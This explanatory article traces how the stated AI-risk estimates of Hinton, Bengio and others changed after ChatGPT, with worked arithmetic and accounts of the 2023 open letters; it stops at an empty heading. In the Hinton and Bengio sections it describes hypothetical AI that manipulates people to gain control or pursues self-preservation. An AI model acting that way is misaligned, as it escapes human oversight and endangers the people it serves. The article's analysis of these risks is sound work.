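# How prominent figures' stated estimates of AI risk have changed since ChatGPT

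## How to read a stated estimate of AI risk

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its own future, while others in the field consider this close to impossible. Specialists had argued about this among themselves for decades before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Since then, reporters, legislators and podcast hosts have asked well-known figures about the risk, and many have answered with a percentage. Several later gave a different percentage, and others kept their number but changed their minds about what companies and governments should do.

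Eight of these figures span most of the range of opinion. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and warned of the danger long before the public paid attention. Paul Christiano used to lead OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei runs its rival Anthropic. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. Their estimates rarely measure the same thing, so finding out whether these eight have changed their minds starts with checking what each number measures.

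### The phrase "p(doom)"

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparably severe, permanent loss. People in AI coined the term, half as a joke, from p(X), the standard notation for the probability of an event X.

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" comes from a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler, who wondered in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong why people had so consistently overestimated it, and suggested that some of them wanted attention. He meant the probability of the world ending from any cause. By late 2021 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was using the phrase in a published discussion of AI, and it spread well beyond AI safety circles after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) introduced it to general readers as a morbid question going round the technology industry.

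In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public post that accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside compared it with a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft crashes.

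Some of the people most worried about AI dislike the term "p(doom)". Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, urged people who want to reduce the risk to stop using it, because two speakers can mean different things by it without noticing. King also thought that it put off ordinary listeners and had become a way to signal group membership. Liron Shapira, who asks guests on the show *Doom Debates* for their p(doom), concedes that arguing over 30% or 70% would waste time, but he defends the question because many guests give answers far outside that range. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark gave more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%, and Shapira thinks that gap explains most of their disagreement about policy.

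Shapira's defence seems right for large differences: stated estimates can separate 0.1% from 50%, but they do little to separate 10% from 15%. Hinton, whose own figure is among the most quoted, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", a remark repeated in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A small shift between two interviews may reflect only how the interviewer worded the question.

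### What has to match before two figures can be compared

The first thing to check in an estimate is which outcome it covers. Hubinger's figure was for extinction. Amodei, who runs the company Hubinger works for, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The two figures don't show that Amodei is the more worried, because things can go really badly without everyone dying. A person's estimate for the broader outcome should be at least as high as their estimate for the narrower one, and it is often much higher. In April 2023, for example, Christiano gave separate figures of about 20% for an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over humanity that people cannot take back, and about 50% for humanity having irreversibly damaged its future in some way soon after building powerful AI.

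Estimates also differ in their time horizon. Hubinger said "within the next decade", while Amodei's 25%, as reported, had no date attached. King found people using p(doom) for death by AI within five to ten years and for death by AI within 80 to 200 years, and noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently meant at any point in the future. The same person can consistently give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100 if they think that present methods will stall but that a later, more capable kind of AI would be very hard to control.

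Many figures are also conditional. They give the probability of catastrophe if something else happens first, and speakers sometimes leave that condition out. The condition is usually the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, or of superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50% in October 2026 if someone builds superintelligence. A person who doubts that anyone will build it soon could agree with Irving's estimate and still report an overall figure of 2%.

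A reader of King's essay pointed out that an estimate depends on what people do about the risk, which speakers hardly ever specify. The probability of catastrophe may be far lower under effective worldwide regulation than if nobody acts. Some speakers seem to assume inaction, as a warning, while others include their guess about how governments will respond. A speaker's estimate can therefore fall because they have more confidence in politicians, even if their view of the technology hasn't changed.

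The last distinction is between an own-model estimate, which reflects only a person's own reasoning, and an all-things-considered estimate, which also takes into account the views of informed people who disagree. Hinton has given both. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his personal estimate from 2024 as "more than 50 percent". The figure the press usually reports, 10–20%, allows for the views of colleagues who are less worried.

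How much this allowance can matter is clearest in a case where someone published the arithmetic. An essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently, put out *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) a year after an essay that had put the figure at 3.38%. On its face that is a fivefold increase in alarm. But the essayist's own-model estimate had gone only from 37.5% to 42.22%. The rest came from a decision to defer less to others. In the earlier essay the writer had cut the own-model figure by a factor of more than ten. In the later one the writer gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%:

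0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

If the writer had kept the old discount, the year's new evidence would have raised the final figure to only about 4%. Even this careful calculation mixes different outcomes, because the superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, which could happen without extinction.

Surveys can at least use the same wording for every respondent, while public figures choose their own. For this reason, Leiss and Smith warn against comparing estimates directly in *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*. Instead of ranking people by percentage, they group them by whether they think outside controls on AI can work.

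### One belief, three numbers

Suppose that someone sees a 60% chance of AGI within 20 years, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Assume for simplicity that the catastrophe would also fall within the 20 years and that lesser AI could not cause one. The overall probability is then

0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, or 18%.

If the chance of catastrophe is a constant r each year, the chance that humanity avoids it for all 20 years is (1 − r)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.82 gives r ≈ 0.0099, or about 1% a year.

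This person can truthfully answer 30%, 18% or 1%, depending on the question. An interviewer who asks "what happens if we get AGI?" will hear 30%, and one who asks about the next 20 years will hear 18%. If the second interview takes place a year after the first, a careless reader will wrongly conclude that the person has become less worried.

An older version of Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article mistakenly listed Bengio at 50%. In the 2023 interview behind that entry, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. The 50% was his estimate of the chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, which was one of the inputs to his 20% estimate.

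### Probability, timeline and policy

A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. If it shortens, their overall estimate of AI risk will rise even if their view of the danger hasn't changed.

| What the person now believes | AGI within 20 years | Catastrophe if AGI arrives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| AGI is closer than it seemed | 90% | 30% | 27% |
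| AGI is easier to control than it seemed | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Both | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The person in the bottom row has revised two major beliefs and still reports 18%, which is a reason to be wary of steady numbers. Someone whose public estimate has not changed for three years may have learned nothing in that time, or may have learned two things whose effects on the estimate cancelled out.

Shorter timelines can also make a person more alarmed even if their overall estimate stays the same. If the same 18% risk is spread over five years instead of 20, the yearly risk rises from about 1% to about 4%, and there is much less time to prepare. People in that position often sound as though their p(doom) has jumped.

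A new policy demand from a company head or a researcher is poor evidence that their estimate of AI risk has changed, unless they connect the two. A person can keep their estimate at 18% and go from opposing a pause in AI development to supporting one, because rival companies now look willing to join or because a government has found a way to check compliance. An estimate can also rise without a new demand, since someone who already wanted a complete halt at 40% has nothing stronger to ask for at 80%.

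### The shared starting points of 2022 and 2023

All eight figures saw the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Two public appeals followed within weeks. Because the appeals asked for different things, the signatures show that a person's view of the risk can be a poor guide to the policy they support.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree, and for labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter described dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation, but it contained no probabilities. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks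 from powerful technologies, dates the letter 22 March, but it became public on 29 March. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk and Bengio, and the total later reached 31,810.

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. He wrote in TIME on the day it came out that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Altman objected instead that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The Decoder found nobody from OpenAI among the first 1,125 signatories.

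On 30 May 2023 a second non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The March letter had demanded a moratorium, as Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, but the May statement made no demand. David Krueger, the academic who proposed the format, hoped that a single sentence would draw a broader consensus than a longer letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed company heads Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as signatories, along with Hinton and Bengio, and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* confirmed that LeCun, then Meta's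 chief AI scientist, was not a signatory.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Not listed | Signed |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Declined | Not listed |
| Paul Christiano | Not listed | Not listed |
| Sam Altman | Not listed; criticised it | Signed |
| Dario Amodei | Not listed | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Not listed |
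| Yann LeCun | Not listed | Did not sign |

"Not listed" means that the name is missing from the published lists of prominent signatories. For the extinction statement, these are roughly the first 190 names on the Center for AI Safety's list. The Center would very likely have included Musk among them if he had signed, so his absence probably means that he did not. The inference is weaker for Christiano, whom few people outside the field knew in 2023.

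Of the eight, only Bengio is known to have signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction risk. Altman signed the statement about six weeks after criticising the call for a pause, and Bill Gates also criticised the call before signing. These positions are consistent, since a person can think a danger is grave and a particular remedy useless. The software engineer Grady Booch signed the pause letter but put his p(doom) at about zero.

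A signature on the May statement doesn't reveal the signatory's estimate of the risk, since someone who puts it at 1% could sign as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%. It may not even show that the signatory had extinction in mind. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed, wrote afterwards that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction".

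## Geoffrey Hinton: a sudden turn, then a steady number

For most of his career, Geoffrey Hinton thought machines smarter than people were a matter for later generations. He told The New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think they were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he gave the same 30 to 50 years when he described his old view on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026.

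In November 2026, at a Toronto lecture series that bears his name, Hinton admitted that he and his peers had always assumed that networks more intelligent than humans would be a good thing (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). When people asked why he worked on AI, he used to quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, who helped create the atomic bomb, on going ahead with anything "technically sweet". He no longer uses the line and now partly regrets his life's work (Alpañés, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*).

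Hinton announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google, giving his age, 75, as one reason. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he also left because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He did not think Google had done anything wrong, but he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without ties to a large technology company.

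### Why digital intelligence may be the better kind

Hinton's argument starts from the fact that brains and artificial neural networks both store what they learn by changing the strengths of the connections between their units. But people can make exact copies of a digital network, and they can't copy a brain.

The connection strengths of a digital network are a list of numbers, so engineers can load the same list onto thousands of machines and they will all behave the same way. Engineers can also give each copy different material to learn from, calculate how that material would change the copy's connections, and apply the average of the changes to every copy. If 1,000 copies each read 1,000 different documents, every copy ends up with most of what there was to learn from all one million. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton told the EmTech Digital conference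 two days after the New York Times article came out.

No two brains have the same wiring, so the connection strengths that hold quantum mechanics in a physicist's head would be useless in anyone else's. The physicist has to put the knowledge into sentences, and a student has to rebuild it from them, which Hinton called "a long, painful process". He also said that "we've got immortality, but it's not for us". A digital network can run again on new hardware as long as someone has kept its connection strengths, while a physicist's unwritten knowledge dies with the physicist.

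His second reason was what large models could already do. He had long believed that computer models were weaker than the brain, but systems like GPT-4 were starting to show common-sense reasoning, and by his estimate they held about a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. In a *60 Minutes* interview that October, covered by Hogg (2023) in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, Hinton put the human brain at about 100 trillion connections and the biggest chatbots at about 1 trillion. Taken literally, a thousand times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections is 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. Nobody can measure knowledge that precisely, but even if Hinton's figure were 1,000 times too high, the chatbots would still hold 100 times as much per connection. He concluded that the way computers train networks might be better than whatever the brain does.

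This comparison leaves out how much material each learner needs. A large model trains on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, so the brain learns far more from each example. That weakens the claim that networks have the better learning method, but it weakens the point about copies much less, because running many copies at once is how a digital system can get through so much material.

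Neither reason implies that AI would harm anyone, so Hinton relied on a separate argument about subgoals, the intermediate aims an agent sets itself in pursuit of a larger one. He argued that an AI that can choose its own subgoals will soon learn that more control helps with almost any goal, and that if it is much smarter than people, it will be good at manipulating them into giving it control. Safety researchers had been making this argument for years. It seems to have become urgent for Hinton once the comparison with brains persuaded him that such systems might be close.

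In a January 2026 lecture at Queen's University in Canada, Hinton still presented digital computation as inherently superior to biological computation, and superintelligent AI as inevitable for that reason, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

### The figures from 2023 to 2026

At the conference in May 2023, Hinton gave no probability, saying only that it was "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. By that autumn, in an exchange with other researchers on X, he had put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction within 30 years at 10% if governments did not regulate it strongly. Retellings tend to omit this condition. For example, 字母榜's Chinese retrospective *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports that he gave a 10% chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity. Other reports from 2023 put his estimate at 10% to 50%.

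Hinton's remarks in June 2024 at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, help explain such a wide range. Answering questions there, he said his own estimate, before accounting for other people's views, was "more than 50 percent", but he did not usually mention it because others thought the risk was lower. After taking their views into account, his estimate was 10–20%.

The gap between them implies a lot of deference. Suppose that his own estimate was exactly 50%, that his colleagues' average was 1%, and that he gave his own view a weight of w:

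w × 50% + (1 − w) × 1% = 10% to 20%

Then w is between about 18% and 39%. Hinton gave no such formula, and if his colleagues' average was above 1%, he was giving his own judgement even less weight. But any figure that combines his view with his colleagues' should change when they change their minds, even if he does not.

The best-known report that Hinton had changed his estimate followed his appearance on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme in December 2024. The presenter asked whether he had changed his analysis of the one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. "Not really, 10 to 20" per cent, he said. Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor who was guest-editing the programme, said Hinton's estimate was going up. "If anything," Hinton replied. News outlets then ran headlines saying he had raised his estimate of the odds of human extinction.

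They were right only by comparison with 2023. Hinton had given METR the same 10–20% six months before, so his estimate did not change in December, and he first answered that he had not really changed his mind, though with "if anything" he conceded some upward drift. His figures are rough guesses, too rough to compare closely, and a slightly different question could easily turn "10" into "10 to 20". Otherwise, the rise since 2023 could be considered bigger than it looks, because the earlier 10% assumed weak regulation and the later figure did not.

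Hinton kept to the same range in 2025. In April he told CBS that there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", calling this a "wild guess". *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him making a much weaker claim with more confidence, that the probability was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. He said nearly all experts could agree on that. A session summary from July, dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), gives 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years. The wording is the summary's, not Hinton's, so the missing 10% is little evidence that he had changed his estimate.

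In September 2026, *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the warning from Anthropic staff that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as saying that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate, but that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%.

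| Date | Setting | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | X | 10% | Extinction, if regulation is weak | 30 years |
| June 2024 | METR | More than 50% (own view); 10–20% (allowing for others) | Existential threat | Not stated |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years, as reported |
| April 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI takeover | Not stated |
| July 2025 | Public interview | 20%, as summarised | Catastrophic harm | 20 years |
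| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10% "not unreasonable" | Extinction | 10 years |
| October 2026 | The Guardian | 10–20%, which he defended | Extinction | "Coming decades", as reported |
| October 2026 | El País | 1%, in the headline | AI "will destroy us" | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Channel 4 | "A significant chance" | Extermination | Not stated |

The 1% estimate in El País is out of line with Hinton's other statements, and one headline is weak evidence that he had become ten times less worried. The headline on Alpañés' interview of 21 October 2026 quotes him as saying that he is no doomer and sees a 1% chance of destruction. Six weeks earlier he had dismissed 1% on *Newsnight*, and eight days earlier he had defended his usual range in the Guardian. He may have offered 1% as a minimum, as he did on CBS, and the headline may have omitted the qualification. He did not sound reassured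 elsewhere that autumn. On the day of the El País interview, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reported his warning that humanity was finished unless AI learned to care about people. A month later, Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him whether AI could really exterminate mankind, and he replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

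Apart from that headline, Hinton's public figure has stayed at 10–20% since mid-2024. His estimate is supposed to take other people's opinions into account, so it is odd that it hasn't changed, given that several prominent researchers had become much more alarmed by September 2026. The most likely explanation is that he settled on a range that sounded serious without sounding extreme, and has repeated it since without recalculating.

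### Less time and new remedies

Hinton's timelines have shortened a great deal. On *Newsnight* he said his estimate had gone from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps ten years or less. 凤凰网 presents this as the time until a possible catastrophe, whereas in 2023 he had used the 30 to 50 years for the arrival of AI smarter than people. The two events need not happen at the same time, but his estimates for both have shortened. In April 2025 he told CBS that AGI could arrive in ten years or less.

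A 10% chance of extinction over ten years means about three times as much risk each year as 10% over 30 years. Hinton has come close to tripling his estimate of the yearly risk in this way, without changing his headline figure. However, on *Newsnight* he was agreeing with someone else's number, and he does not always give the same period for his own.

His remedies have changed even more. In 2023 he had none, and told the EmTech audience that he wished he had "a nice, simple solution". He said that stopping AI development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries competed. This fits with his absence from the pause letter's published list and his signing of the extinction statement that May. His one source of hope was that every country had a reason to cooperate, since an AI takeover would be bad for all of them. He made the same point on *Newsnight*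 three years later, but wondered whether they would cooperate in time.

By August 2025 Hinton had outlined a technical answer, which was to give AI a "maternal instinct" so that it would look after weaker humans and not try to dominate them (Fortune, 2025). He argued that a superintelligent AI would want to survive and gain control, so any plan that relied on people staying in charge would fail. He based the proposal on a baby and its mother, the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He had mentioned the same case on Radio 4 in December 2024, but as a rare exception rather than a model to copy.

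An example Hinton gave The Atlantic in September 2026 helps explain why he thinks caring matters more than obedience. If someone told an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could have a better world to live in. But that understanding wouldn't protect people if the system's main concern was to complete its task, as Hinton said is the case with today's systems (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

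The proposal sets a goal but offers no method. Evolution took millions of years to produce maternal care, and nobody knows how to train an equivalent into a neural network. One standard technique rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and Hinton said in his Toronto lecture that this "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". So he has restated the alignment problem with a different target. The new target does have an advantage, since obedience protects people only while they can enforce it, and a system that cared about them might remain safe once they no longer can.

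Hinton told The Atlantic that even a "very benevolent" superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done. Unlike a baby, humanity might never grow up and take charge of its own life. Many people count a permanent loss of control over the future as an existential catastrophe, so a motherly AI could save everyone's life and still bring about an outcome they had hoped to avoid.

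Hinton has also asked governments for increasingly specific measures. In April 2025 he wanted the public to press governments to "do something serious" while companies lobbied for less regulation. In September 2026 he called for independent government evaluators to test AI models, and compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration's safety checks on medicines. He thought leading labs' support for a slowdown was better than nothing, but not enough. On 13 October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record containment failures.

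It is less clear whether he now wants to slow AI down. He told The Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Two months later, Kennedy placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down quickly, and reported that he rejected Anthropic's case for continuing because China might get there first. He may have changed his mind, or he may want to slow AI down only until someone can steer it. Either position goes further than his 2023 view that competition made AI development inevitable.

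His deadlines have become very short. After a closed briefing for senators on 16 September 2026, he told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. In October he gave humanity "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" it was creating. Booth (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* that in early November Hinton warned that AI could cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems, and said that people might have been better off never developing AI. Later that month he told Kennedy that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, was close.

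### The exchange with Jensen Huang

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the dominant AI chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the 10–20% estimate that Hinton had repeated for two years. Huang told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and had no basis in science, as reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. When the podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate, he replied that it was "not grounded on science" and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," remarks that Scribner (2026) collected in *Enough predictions*. He called such predictions hurtful because they could frighten young people out of going to college, and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

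Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, summarises his reply as pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific. Hinton said that anyone who heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would refuse to board it, and that if AI takes over "you don't get a second chance". 字母榜 adds the sharper remark that nobody can assess this risk scientifically, so everyone relies on hunches, which tend to match their financial interests.

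Huang is right that Hinton's number did not come from research, and Hinton had said so himself, on CBS in 2025 and again on CNN the month before Huang's interview. But this does not show that the risk is small. If nobody can calculate the probability of something without precedent, nobody can calculate that it is close to zero, and anyone who is sure the risk is that low needs an argument at least as good as the one Huang demands from Hinton.

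The criticism of Hinton's forecasting record is partly fair. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. He has also underestimated AI's progress. In 2025 he said of AI, "10 years ago I didn't believe we'd get here," a remark repeated in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* (2026). His errors in both directions are a good reason to doubt his ten-year horizon.

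His extinction estimate, however, has not been proven wrong. If a 10–20% risk is spread evenly over 30 years, humanity had a 98–99% chance of surviving the first three. The same arithmetic also supports Huang's case, because a claim that almost nobody could refute for decades is far from ordinary science.

Huang's complaint about frightened students is more about jobs than extinction. Hinton also worries about jobs, and told CBS in 2025 that he had changed his mind and now thought AI could put people out of work. A discouraging prediction can still be true, so the harm it does is a reason to state it carefully but isn't evidence against it.

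The bus comparison helps explain why Hinton uses a number, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do. Most people would also refuse to board a bus with a 1% chance of crashing, so his point holds even if his estimate is ten times too high. But staying off a bus is a minor inconvenience, while giving up AI would mean losing the medical advances Hinton expects from it. A patient with a fatal illness may sensibly accept an operation with a 10% risk of death, but will first want to know whether a safer one is available. The government testing Hinton recommends would be a similar check for safer options.

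## Yoshua Bengio: alarm in 2023 and the search for a safe design

Yoshua Bengio began warning about AI in March 2023, a few weeks before Hinton left Google. That August, he told TIME that the two had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". He has since borrowed from Hinton, whom he credits with the point that digital networks can pass on what they learn far faster than people can. Unlike Hinton, Bengio explained which estimates went into his probability. He now spends most of his time on a single technical remedy.

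### Why he had not looked

Before ChatGPT, Bengio thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away", as he recalled in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from the summer of 2023. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, dated 24 June 2023, gives his earlier range as 20 to 100 years. On The New Yorker Radio Hour he said that most AI researchers had expected something as capable as ChatGPT in 10 or 20 years, and human-level AI in perhaps 50. The accounts differ, but in all of them the danger was distant enough that he could leave it to others.

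Bengio had heard warnings about AI before 2023. One of his master's students was David Krueger, who was already worried and who later proposed the format of the one-sentence extinction statement. In 2019 Bengio read an early version of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of AI. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good course. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises an April 2026 podcast interview in which he responded to a report that he had called such fears "ridiculous" in 2019. Bengio thought he had meant the plot of the *Terminator* films, but he admitted that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was remote.

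Bengio's explanation for overlooking the risk has become more self-critical. In the 2023 essay, he mostly blamed how far off human-level AI had seemed, though he conceded that he was "somehow looking the other way". In the 2026 interview he said, "you want to feel good about your work. That's it. It's not money." That October, in an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) called it "motivated reasoning, believing what I needed to believe". He was urging safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs, and a confession suited that purpose. But he had said on the radio in 2023 that it is "more psychologically comfortable" to think your own work is good for humanity, so he did not invent the explanation for the letter.

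### The winter of 2022–23

Bengio at first looked for ChatGPT's failures, and took the ones he found as a sign that AI was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked, and above all by its mastery of language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, probably because of more computing power and more or better data rather than any new principle. Bengio had spent over two years on his own method for closing the remaining gap in reasoning. If scale had already achieved so much, and a method like his could supply the rest, human-level AI might be close.

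In 2023 Bengio cut his estimate to 5 to 20 years. The essay gives this range for human-level AI with 90% confidence, and the FAQ gives it for superhuman AI with 95% confidence. The difference matters little if, as he argued, the advantages of digital hardware would automatically make human-level AI superhuman. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that AI could surpass people in most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. His range therefore changed from 2028 to 2043 to between 2030 and 2035. The latest date is now eight years earlier, although "could" is a weaker claim than 90% confidence.

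The shorter timeline alarmed Bengio because he no longer thought powerful AI would be easy to control. He used to assume that people would simply build it to do what they want, but Russell's book had made him doubt that, and his reading on AI safety in 2023 convinced him that nobody knew how. In Lovely's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he described combining this with the shorter timeline as "one plus one equals two".

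By his own account, even this was not enough to make Bengio act. He told Pomeroy and Whiting in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* that he had a one-year-old grandson and wondered whether the boy would have a life, or live in a democracy, at 21. Bengio thinks reason alone is too weak to overcome the wish to feel good about one's work, and that he needed a stronger emotion, love for his family. He signed both of that spring's public appeals.

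On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a widely seen headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In his essay, Bengio denies ever having said so, to the BBC or anyone else. He writes that he told the BBC the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful, and that he meant he was reconsidering whether his research matched his values. Because he disputes it, the headline is not reliable evidence of how he felt.

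Bengio has publicly expressed regret. He told TIME that the feeling was like learning you had "been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". In his open letter of October 2026, he wondered whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to those who warned them much earlier.

### How he reached 20%

The FAQ invites experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe in four steps, each assuming that society makes no relevant changes to its rules.

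| Term | Probability that... | Made-up value |
|---|---|---|
| P_A | within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford | 40% |
| P_B | given A, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic | 50% |
| P_C | given A, someone's instructions make such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself | 20% |
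| P_D | given A and either B or C, existing defences prevent the catastrophe | 70% |

Bengio combines them as follows:

risk = P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. It is easiest to find by working out the chance that neither does and subtracting that from one. With the made-up values, which are not Bengio's, the result is

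0.4 × [1 − 0.5 × 0.8] × 0.3 = 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

The formula treats B and C as independent once A is true. If the same carelessness makes both likely, they will tend to happen together, and the formula will somewhat overstate the risk.

Bengio adds that giving 1,000 times fewer people access to such AI would cut the risk by almost as much. This follows from the word "someone" in B and C. Suppose a million people have access, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a disastrous instruction. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. With 1,000 people it is about 0.1%, more than 600 times lower.

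He also recommends calculating the risk for each set of plausible answers and then averaging the results. Averaging the answers first can give a very different figure. Suppose one expert puts both P_A and the chance that defences fail at 90%, a second puts both at 10%, and the two experts agree that B or C is certain to happen. Their results are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Someone who averaged their answers first would multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%.

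Three weeks after the FAQ came out, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported Bengio's own estimate. He told its programme *Background Briefing* that he had "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He based this partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a figure Wikipedia once mistook for his overall estimate. He put the chance that people or AI itself would then turn the technology against humanity at more than 50%, and the chance of holding off such attacks at "maybe 50 per cent". These are the stages of the FAQ formula, with B and C merged. Their product is between 12.5% and 25%, or exactly 20% if by "more than 50%" he meant 80%.

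Bengio's 20% is an estimate of catastrophe rather than extinction, and in his FAQ he counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic, along with mass death. The figure also seems to exclude any AI that arrives more than ten years later, and he may have assumed, as in the FAQ, that governments would not adopt the new regulation he recommends. It therefore can't be compared directly with Hinton's 10% for extinction within 30 years.

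### From theory to incidents

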